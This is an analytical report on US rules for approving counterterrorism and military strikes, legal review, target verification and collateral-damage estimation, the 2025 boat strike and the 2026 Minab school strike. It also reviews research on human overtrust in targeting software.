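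Donald Trump's first administration replaced this system with the *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now proposed "operating principles", which could cover a whole campaign and had to state the level at which officers could approve strikes within it. The president had to approve proposals against a new group, and proposals in some other situations that censors have blacked out. Otherwise, the deputies could give final agreement. The requirement of near certainty about non-combatants remained. Censors also blacked out the standard for whether the target is present, so the public text does not show whether it became looser.

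Joe Biden signed another policy in October 2022, and officials released part of it the following year as the U.S. government's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2023). It returned the decision to the president, who approved a plan for each country and the name of each person whom agencies could target there. Kokotakis (2023), in *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*, summarises this as a duty to obtain the president's permission for strikes outside conventional war zones. Under the released text, however, an agency could attack an approved person without a fresh presidential decision until the next annual review. Attacks on anyone else needed a special exception from the president.

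Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) describes these rules as the framework in use since then. The public learned of the change about a month later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that commanders no longer needed Washington's approval for each air strike, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed this on 28 February.

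| Policy | Who approves | Certainty about the target | Certainty about non-combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Agency head if the others agree, otherwise the president | Near certainty of identity and presence | Near certainty that none will be hurt |
| 2017 | President for new groups and some other cases; officers at the level set in each plan approve strikes | Blacked out | Near certainty |
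| 2022 | President, for country plans and named people | Near certainty of membership in a covered group; other wording partly blacked out | Near certainty |
| Since January 2025 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

The standard for protecting non-combatants is the same in every row. The larger changes are in who judges whether a strike meets it and how soon others are told. The 2013 and 2022 policies required a first report within 48 hours of a strike. The 2017 policy allowed 14 days after the end of an operation or a whole campaign, unless officials reconsidered the plan sooner, so in a long campaign the report could come months after a particular strike.

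All three policies let officials depart from their standards in some circumstances, and all leave room for self-defence. The 2017 policy's standards do not apply to the defence of American units and partner forces. The 2022 policy also does not stop agencies from defending other Americans and foreign allies who are under attack or facing imminent attack. A partner force that advances into hostile territory with American advisers will often come under fire, and strikes to support it can then count as defensive even though its commanders chose to advance.

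Air Force Times reports that the current rules also require targets to have an official terrorist designation already. If designation alone were enough, the practice would be looser than the written policy. The State Department designates groups mainly to freeze their money and punish their supporters. The 2017 text requires that the United States may lawfully use force against a group, and that the group is fighting the United States or poses a continuing, imminent threat. The official who described the designation requirement may have been speaking loosely.

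### What the legal adviser can and cannot stop

An analyst tries to establish whether a man in an image is a particular commander. A legal adviser must decide whether the force may lawfully kill him if he is, given the location and the weapon. That decision depends partly on the evidence, so lawyers must examine the intelligence themselves. CBS News reports that military lawyers review it throughout the planning of a deliberate strike to determine whether the people in question are lawful targets.

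The 2013 policy gave lawyers something close to a veto at the planning stage, because a nomination went forward to the deputies only if the proposed action was lawful. In an operations room, a commander can reject the lawyer's advice, but will then find it hard to claim an honest mistake later. A lawyer's approval does not make an unlawful attack lawful, but it can make the people who relied on it harder to prosecute.

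Military lawyers also have to work within the opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Once that office has concluded that the president may use force against a group, a military lawyer has little room to object to the campaign, but can still object to a particular strike, for instance because there are children in the house.

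Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with the independent legal advice military lawyers give to commanders and service leaders. But it does not prevent the president or the defence secretary from replacing the most senior lawyers.

On 21 February 2025, Hegseth moved to replace the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the officers who head each service's legal corps. The Particle.news digest *Trump Administration Eases Restrictions on U.S. Military Strikes and Raids* describes the dismissed lawyers as responsible for vetting strikes and quotes Hegseth calling their roles "roadblocks". The description is a little misleading, because lawyers attached to operational commands vet individual strikes, while the judge advocates general run the corps in which those lawyers make their careers.

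The dismissals probably made the remaining lawyers more reluctant to object. A colonel who has seen three heads of service lose their jobs, and heard the defence secretary's opinion of legal obstacles, has a reason to keep her doubts to herself. The dismissals removed no step from the legal review of a strike, and they did not cause the return to the 2017 rules, which had happened three weeks earlier. In September 2025 the Pentagon also approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to work temporarily as immigration judges, which left fewer for other duties.

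It is unknown how far the advice has changed, because legal advice on strikes is normally secret. The best evidence would be the number of strikes that lawyers advised against before and after February 2025. Without those figures, the fear that lawyers have become more compliant is reasonable but unproven.

### The duty to refuse

Soldiers must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would recognise it as criminal. In the best-known early case, a German submarine sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* in June 1918 and then fired on people in the ship's lifeboats. In 1921 a German court convicted two of the submarine's officers, who had acted under their captain's orders. The judges reasoned that the orders were no defence because everyone knew it was unlawful to kill defenceless people in lifeboats.

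Very few orders are that clear. American military courts presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys risks being wrong. The pilot in the earlier example, who bombed a clinic that her files listed as a barracks, would have had no reason to refuse. If she had suspected a mistake, she could have asked for another check, but an error in a file does not make an order manifestly criminal.

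A lawyer's approval makes refusal even harder. A junior operator who is uneasy about a strike will hesitate to contradict a colonel with legal training, and may be right to hesitate, since the colonel probably knows more. The crew may also assume that anyone with a serious objection would already have spoken. Refusal is also less likely to stop a missile strike than a planned massacre, which requires many people to cooperate. A launch needs only a few people for a few minutes, and a commander can often find another crew.

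### Australia's Accountable Officer

American strike policies specify who approves an attack. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) instead ties accountability to the AI system. A named official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for the system's military use and cannot pass that duty to the technology.

One official is accountable for a system while the department is buying it, and another takes over when it enters service. Before the handover, the first official must record the system's risks and limits and communicate them to the second. An officer who delegates authority down the chain of command stays accountable. The officer also chooses how people will control the system, for instance whether a person must approve each action, and must ensure that users are trained.

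The Accountable Officer need not be the commander who approves a strike. The department gives the examples of officials who manage, sponsor or design a capability. If targeting software wrongly identified a farmer as a fighter, the Accountable Officer would answer for the software and the commander for the attack. The policy covers the commander too, because every official remains accountable for their own contribution. This is better than making the commander alone answer for a fault in software that someone else bought.

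The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* objects to a related rule, which requires the connection between a system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. The article concerns electronic warfare systems that learn in the field, and points out that even the developers of leading AI models cannot trace how inputs become outputs through billions of parameters. An officer could then be personally accountable for behaviour that nobody can explain. The objection is strong if "traceable" means that the model's reasoning must be fully explained. If it means keeping a reliable record of inputs, outputs and who acted on them, the rule is demanding but achievable.

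*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes keeping such records automatically. Software would check each action against the commander's written limits, and could block certain kinds of attack until several designated officers had separately authorised them. The proposal has not yet been tested in combat, and its detailed treatment of lethal autonomous weapons is still to come. Even a perfect record of who approved an attack would not show that the attack was lawful.

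### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

In one recent American case, there is no doubt about who gave the order. On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. The first missile killed nine of the 11 people on board.

Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reports that the two survivors pulled themselves onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. They drifted for about 45 minutes, during which Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, asked his senior legal adviser whether the military could attack them again. A second missile then struck on Bradley's order, two more followed, and both men died.

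Accounts differ on what Bradley's own superiors had ordered. The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody on the boat. Hegseth denied it, and lawmakers who heard Bradley's classified account said that Bradley denied receiving such an order. The White House said that Hegseth had authorised Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had acted within his authority. It stated in its 2026 report that Trump ordered the wider campaign.

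The legal adviser has given no public account of the advice. An anonymous lawmaker told Turse that, according to Bradley, the adviser had considered a second strike lawful and nobody in the room had objected. Bradley's command confirmed only that he had sought his lawyer's advice and then made a decision. The advice may have depended on whether Bradley asked about attacking the wreck or about killing the two men on it.

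Critics argue that the whole campaign is unlawful. The administration has told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and the White House report also cites self-defence and the president's constitutional powers. The report records no change in the groups covered by the 2001 law that authorised force after the September 11 attacks, so Congress does not appear to have authorised the strikes. Many legal scholars deny that drug smuggling amounts to an armed attack or an armed conflict. If they are right, the men were criminal suspects, whom officials may kill only to prevent an imminent threat to life, and both the first missile and the second were unlawful. NBC News has reported that the senior lawyer at the regional command raised legal concerns before the strikes began and that more senior officials overruled them. The Pentagon denies this.

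Even if there was an armed conflict and the men were fighters, the follow-up strike would be very hard to defend. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking told Turse that the admiral did not regard the waving as a "two-arm surrender". But shipwrecked people are protected whether or not they surrender, as long as they refrain from hostile acts. The Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual* uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

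The best defence is that Bradley was attacking the boat, or that the men were still in the fight. Senator Tom Cotton, who watched the video, said the men were trying to turn the boat back over and continue. Six people who saw it told Turse the men were shipwrecked, helpless or clearly in distress. Even if cocaine in a capsized hull could be a military objective, Bradley would have had to explain why destroying it could not wait for a rescue when forty-five minutes had already passed.

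This decision was well controlled by most of the standards people propose for human control of machines. Bradley, a senior officer, made it personally, with live video, a lawyer to consult and far more time than an officer who approves a machine's target in seconds. No autonomous weapon chose the men. An Accountable Officer would have added little, because everyone already knew who gave the order. The legal objection is to what Bradley decided and to the campaign that led to the decision, and closer human involvement would not resolve either problem.

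It is also unclear whether the 2017 rules governed the strike. They generally make capture the preferred option and require near certainty that non-combatants will be safe, but they allow exceptions, and the White House report does not explain how officials applied them at sea.

Congressional committees began looking into the strike after the Post's report, and Bradley briefed lawmakers in December 2025. That month the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, indicated he was ready to end his inquiry, and Hegseth refused to release the full video to the public. As of early December 2026, no official finding on whether the follow-up strike was lawful appears to be public.

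The campaign has continued. It had killed at least 208 people by mid-June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026), and 227 by September, according to Turse's *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (2026). In August, Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's annual casualty report put the number of civilians killed in these strikes at zero. That figure is hard to reconcile with the admission that one boat may have carried victims of human trafficking, which Turse's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) describes. Another strike killed six people on 30 November, and Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026) reported that the legality of the strikes was still in question.

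## Checking the target and estimating civilian harm before a strike

Admiral Bradley could watch the two survivors on live video before he ordered the second strike, but an officer who approves an attack on a building may have only a file that strangers compiled years earlier. Armed forces therefore put planned targets through checks. Some establish whether the target matches its file, and others estimate how the attack would harm civilians.

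### The checks in order

The target file is a database entry that gives a building's coordinates, its function and the date when an analyst last reviewed it. In the United States, much of this information comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Everyone who handles the target afterwards starts from that entry. The review date shows how long a mistake could have gone unnoticed, though an old entry may still be correct, since most barracks remain in use as barracks. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab school strike, American doctrine requires current data, and officers may not simply accept a code from the database.

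The next step is positive identification, which American forces define as reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target. Drone footage may be enough to identify a tank in a field, but it shows little about who is inside a building, so analysts look for signs of the building's current use, such as guards or a playground.

Staff also compare the target with the no-strike list. A public American instruction from 2012 puts hospitals, schools and places of worship in a more sensitive category than places such as homes. The list can protect only places that someone has added to it, so a school that opened last year may be missing. That doesn't make the school a military objective. Under Additional Protocol I, a school is presumed civilian in cases of doubt.

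Careful analysts then look for a second source, preferably of a different kind, such as an intercepted call to support a satellite image. Agreement between sources is weak evidence unless they are independent, and in Khowst one report may have shaped the others.

The American method for estimating collateral damage has five levels, and staff stop at the first that shows a low enough risk to civilians. At level 1, they check whether any civilian or protected object is close enough for the force's weapons to harm it. If one is, they compare broad classes of weapon at level 2 and particular warheads and fuses at level 3. Level 4 adds details such as the direction of attack and the strength of neighbouring walls. If civilians are still at risk, staff estimate casualties at level 5 by multiplying the number of people likely to be there at that hour by the share the weapon would kill or injure.

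The estimate is rough, even though it is given in decimals. Population figures often come from general tables for day and night, and the method doesn't predict unexpected passers-by or bombs that miss. It also mainly covers people around the target, so if a building full of children is listed as a depot and staff don't know that civilians are inside, the estimate can be close to zero.

Planners can lower the estimate of civilian harm by choosing a smaller weapon or a time when fewer civilians are nearby. The aircrew checks the target again just before firing, and the law requires them to call off the attack if they find it isn't a military objective. Crews can steer some guided bombs into an empty field even after releasing them. A ship may launch a Tomahawk cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away, with no crew flying over the target. Operators can send new instructions to newer Tomahawks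 in flight, but somebody has to be watching the target and know that something is wrong.

### Casualty thresholds

Many forces set a casualty threshold, a number of expected civilian deaths or injuries above which someone more senior must decide whether to strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them. Journalists who examined Israeli orders reported that from 7 October 2023 mid-ranking officers could approve strikes in Gaza that each endangered up to 20 civilians.

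The threshold only determines who decides. It doesn't limit how many civilians a force may kill or replace the test of proportionality. A strike expected to kill five civilians may be excessive if the target is one truck, even though a junior officer has authority to approve it. A strike above the threshold may be lawful if the target is important enough.

Thresholds give a senior commander the chance to refuse a strike, and staff know that a high estimate will cause delay. This can improve planning, because staff may choose a smaller bomb to avoid the delay. It can also tempt them to choose assumptions that keep the estimate low. If the limit is 10 and many estimates come out at 9, somebody should check how the staff counted the people.

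### An invented strike on a rocket store

Suppose an enemy army keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a market town. Its entry in the target database is eight months old. An analyst compares the entry with yesterday's satellite image and finds the same building, with guards at the gate and a new bakery 60 metres to the south. A drone watches for six hours and films soldiers loading long crates onto launcher trucks. In an intercepted call, a driver says he has to collect rockets there. The no-strike list includes a clinic 140 metres to the north but not the bakery, so staff add the bakery to their map.

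The commander first asks for a large bomb that could injure people up to 250 metres away. The clinic, the bakery and eight houses lie within that distance, so the plan fails at level 1. Adding a guidance kit at level 2 makes the bomb more accurate but doesn't reduce the blast. At level 3, planners switch to a smaller bomb with a delayed fuse, which explodes inside the building and reduces the distance to 65 metres. The clinic and seven of the houses are now outside that distance. At level 4, planners choose a direction of attack that throws debris away from the bakery, which has thick concrete walls. One house and a stretch of street remain at risk.

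At level 5, staff assume the bomb would kill or injure 40 percent of the people in the house and 50 percent of those in the street.

| Time | People in the house | People in the street | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 10 a.m. | 1 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 2 p.m. | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

In this force, a brigade commander may approve a strike if the estimate of civilian harm is below 1. The commander of the whole force decides if it is at least 1 but below 10, and the defence minister decides if it is 10 or more. The estimate for an attack at 2 p.m. is below 1, so the brigade commander can approve it. The legal adviser agrees that the expected harm is not excessive, because the store supplies nightly rocket attacks on a city.

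If the two people's fates are independent, the chance that both escape is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. By approving a strike with an estimate of 0.9, the brigade commander is therefore accepting a 70 percent chance of hurting at least one civilian.

At 1.58 p.m. the crew sees a bus with 20 children stop in the street. The estimate rises to 10.9, which would make the strike the minister's decision, and the crew simply waits. The bus leaves at 2.04 p.m. The crew checks the street again and strikes two minutes later.

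Now suppose that the enemy moved the rockets out five months ago and a flour merchant with 30 employees moved in. The new image and the drone would probably reveal this, but a busy staff might skip both because the database marks the target as valid. They might also accept the old report that the entry was based on as a second source. The casualty estimate would still be 0.9 because it would not count the 30 employees, and the lawyer would weigh that figure against the value of a rocket store that no longer exists. If the crew saw flour sacks on a lorry, they might take them for camouflage.

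### Why several checks can miss the same error

A series of checks looks very safe if each works independently. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of wrong targets, and a miss at one check does not make a miss at the next more likely. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, wrong targets will pass all three. If 20 of a force's 1,000 targets are wrong, it can expect to strike an average of 0.02 wrong targets, or one in every 50 campaigns of that size.

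If 20 percent of the errors instead come from a shared record that all three checks take as true, none of the checks can catch those errors. The share that gets through is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 20 percent, so the same force can expect to strike four of its 20 wrong targets.

More checks of the same kind hardly help, as the results for 1,000 such errors show:

| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
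|---|---|
| Three checks, 200 errors from the shared record | 201 |
| A fourth check that relies on the same record | 200 |
| Three checks that each miss 5 percent instead of 10 | 200 |
| Half of the shared record's errors corrected beforehand | 101 |
| A fourth check that uses a fresh image and misses 10 percent | 20 |

The fresh image does so much better because it doesn't depend on the record.

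Checks can also fail together even when they don't rely on the same record, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. If each check misses 2 percent of the easy errors and 18 percent of the hard ones, and half of all errors are hard, each check still misses 10 percent on average. But about 3 errors in 1,000 now pass all three checks, compared with 1 in 1,000 if all errors were equally hard to spot, and nearly all of those 3 are hard ones. A barracks converted into a school, with the same roof and address, is likely to be a hard case for anyone working from old overhead pictures.

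Repeated checks can miss the same mistake when they rely on the same records. In May 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. Just Security mentions the reported use of an outdated map, but the later checks also failed because the military's databases still placed the embassy at its former address. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that the reviews had been circular, since they compared the target with a database that already contained the mistake. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and telephoned colleagues, but the bombing went ahead.

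### How a school in Minab stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab shared a block with buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. Most reports call it a girls' school, but boys also studied there, on a separate floor. In 2013 the building was inside the naval base's wall. Using satellite images, the Washington Post (2026) found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. According to Just Security, the watchtowers were also gone, the walls were blue and pink, and the school had had an online presence for years.

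The DIA still coded the building as part of the military installation. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly drew up coordinates from that record without checking whether it was current. Two people familiar with the strike gave The Washington Post a slightly different account, in which intelligence had tagged the school as a factory or an arms depot.

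The officers did receive warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* summarises an investigation by CNN. According to CNN's three sources, alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly told users to re-verify outdated intelligence. A later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The commanders have given no public explanation.

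The shared record explains much of what went wrong. Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the mistake. An officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have forecast very little civilian harm. Senators asked in March about the no-strike list, but there is still no public answer on whether the school was on it.

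By CNN's account, the warnings correctly identified the weak point and people overrode them, which is a different kind of failure. A better alert would not have helped if commanders could dismiss it. The obvious remedy is to block a flagged target until somebody records the date of a new image and signs for it, but this could create a lot of routine work. If only 20 of 1,000 flagged buildings had changed, 49 of every 50 warnings would lead to no correction, and tired officers might start signing without looking. A force could reduce that risk by first checking the buildings that have civilian neighbours or have gone longest without a review.

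### The morning of 28 February 2026

The war began on a Saturday, a working day in Iran, and the first air strikes landed at about 9.45 a.m. local time. Staff at the school began calling parents to collect their children. Just Security puts the first hit on the school between 10.00 and 10.45 a.m., while the research group Forensic Architecture later put it at about 11.22 a.m.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk striking the naval base next door that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have used Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight points in the compound where weapons had exploded. The damage at five of them suggested that a munition had come through the roof, which fits aimed strikes on separate buildings much better than one stray missile.

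The number of missiles that hit the school is less clear. Just Security describes three strikes, but later investigations confirmed two impacts, and AP (2026) still listed the number among the unanswered questions in July. According to Forensic Architecture, nine strikes hit the area within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building struck. The group also describes later strikes, after Iranian media began reporting at 1.47 p.m. that a girls' school had been hit.

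### Counting the dead

Death tolls for the strike range from 156 to 182. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave early minimum counts on the same day in March. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) cited a figure from Iranian officials in May. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the counts by Minab's prosecutor and by a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council.

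| Origin of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, March | At least 165 civilians |
| The Intercept, March | At least 175, most of them children |
| Iranian officials, quoted by Stewart and Zengerle, May | More than 175 children and teachers |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen, July | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Minab's prosecutor, quoted by Shalev, September | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
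| UN fact-finding mission, quoted by Shalev, September | 157, including 123 children |

The last two figures are probably the most reliable. Rescuers and officials produced the early numbers while people were still searching the rubble, and some bodies were in fragments. The prosecutor's count is itemised, listing 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child besides the children. An Iranian official had little reason to understate the toll. The mission's three additional children may be the three whose remains searchers never found.

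The conflict monitor Airwars compiled its own public record of names and ages. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

### What is known about AI's part

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the Iran war, helps intelligence officers find points of interest in large amounts of data. It is not publicly known whether the system had any role in selecting the school. According to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed a kind of human error that is common in wartime.

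Later accounts give technology a larger role. Bloomberg News reported on 18 September 2026 that officials described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures". In the final days of February, Trump had asked for an overwhelming aerial assault, which left less time to compile targets. The officials also mentioned gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian protection staff, and too much reliance on AI.

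These accounts are compatible. The wrong classification came from a record about ten years out of date, so it could have happened without AI. Software could still have made matters worse by presenting the old code alongside newer data. Just Security warns that a tool that took in old DIA codes might have "laundered" the error by making it look like confident analysis. Software may also have let the force prepare more targets than its staff could check.

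Investigators would need the platform's records to establish what happened. These should show who or what first proposed the building as a target, which data the screen displayed, and who dismissed the warnings. The clearest account so far of the software's role comes from CNN's sources, who say it correctly warned people.

### The inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, according to an American official quoted by AP (2026). Within a week, analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By 11 March, news organisations were reporting that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion and traced the error to outdated target data.

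The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a report in April. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was nearly finished. He called it complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle reported. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that lawmakers were still asking for the results.

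By early July, commanders had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, according to Cohen's sources. At that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. The sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One of them said that leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's statements about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The DIA's director later lost his job. An American official instead told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together. One of the sources disputed this, saying both could have happened at once.

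Whichever account is right, the delay had practical consequences. Cohen reports that, while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran, CENTCOM allowed only a few officers to see what the inquiry had learned from its interviews. If other entries in the database were equally old, the people approving those strikes needed to know how their colleagues had gone wrong by relying on this one.

In September the UN mission published its own findings, which cited attacks on the school and on civilian areas, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had been reckless about the risk that it was a civilian building. Its investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev.

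Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us", and said later that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. He also accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. When Representative Thomas Massie cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth on 9 November, the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings or formally accepted responsibility.

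### Whether better precautions were feasible

The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and resources available and the military situation. A patrol under fire can do little checking, but the planners of an attack on a permanent building can usually do much more.

Just Security concludes that the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with this standard, because the building was a fixed installation, American sensors could observe the area, and ordinary commercial images showed that the building's use had changed. Failing to verify the target would then be a separate breach from attacking a civilian object. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the use of outdated intelligence as evidence that American forces did not take all feasible precautions.

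The United States holds that an attack complies with the rule of distinction if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. This helps an officer who relied on reasonable but wrong information. It is of limited help here because whether the belief was reasonable depends on whether anyone should have checked such an old file after a warning. Whether any individual committed a crime is a separate question with a stricter test.

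The best defence for not checking flagged target files is lack of time. CENTCOM had to prepare a very large number of targets for the opening of the war, and a surprise attack can lose its value if planners wait until every file is perfect. But checking a file against a recent image need not take long. At 15 minutes per file, 32 analysts could check 1,000 flagged files in one eight-hour shift. Unclear images would take longer, and the number of flagged files is not public.

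The government also largely set its own deadline. Massie's remark that "There's no fog of war on the first day" is too simple, because planners may have good military reasons for choosing a particular day. If Cooper is right about the cruise missiles, they had a reason to attack the base early. But that reason applied to the base's missiles and launchers and did not require hitting every building in the old compound at once. Planners could have struck the confirmed military buildings first and delayed strikes on any building whose file carried a warning.

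Even if the target file had been correct, the target would still have been next to a school. Planners would then have had to consider the time of the strike and the size of the weapons. The classrooms would have been empty at night, so attacking nearby buildings on a school morning would have needed a strong military reason. Iran had duties too, and Human Rights Watch argues that if the neighbouring buildings were in military use, the Iranian authorities put the children at unnecessary risk. An attacker must still verify its target even if the defender has breached its own duties.

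The duty of care continues after the first missile lands, so the timing of the later strikes matters. If both impacts on the school came within the opening minute and a half, nobody had time to learn of the mistake and stop the second. If the second came hours later, after Iranian media had reported that a school had been hit, there was time to review the target again. Launch records would show which is true and whether anyone reviewed the target between the two impacts.

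## Whether a human reviewer really checks the machine

Requiring a person to approve every strike does not prevent officers from accepting a wrong suggestion from decision-support software, which is the more common fear. It also does not prevent them from overriding a correct warning, as commanders at Minab reportedly did.

Human review is effective if it stops most wrong targets without stopping too many right ones. The reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the system being checked, such as fresh drone footage, because a summary written by the software will repeat the software's mistakes. The reviewer also needs time to study that information and enough training to know what the system tends to get wrong. Reviewers must be free to reject a target without being penalised, including by getting a reputation for slowing everyone down.

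Approval rates alone are a poor measure of how carefully a reviewer checks targets. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. A careless reviewer approves all 1,000, while a perfect one approves 980, so their approval rates differ by only two percentage points. To tell the two reviewers apart, an assessor must know which targets were wrong.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farmer the software has marked as a fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared, for example by overlooking a playground the software didn't flag.

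Better software can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards the ship.

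### What the experiments found

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

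When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online, where it was worse than chance.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they received no feedback that would have shown them it was useless. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers and couldn't see the symbol again, so deferring to an apparently competent adviser was fairly reasonable. The experiment therefore mainly shows what people do when they have no independent information. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedure.

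Time pressure also seems to increase reliance on software. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated face recognition program's answer, and then answered again. They knew that the program was right 92.3 percent of the time. Seeing its answer improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But on average they were less accurate than the program alone, and their accuracy fell when it was wrong.

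Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then usually received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst. After the algorithm's advice, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake.

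In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the statistical model's estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Training may have helped the cadets, but they were also better at the task itself, answering 77 percent correctly during practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians.

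Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. Those percentages are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include nearly every round with an algorithm's advice, even those in which a cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier rounds and received an algorithm's advice in roughly four of every nine, or about 524, and the analysis includes 516.

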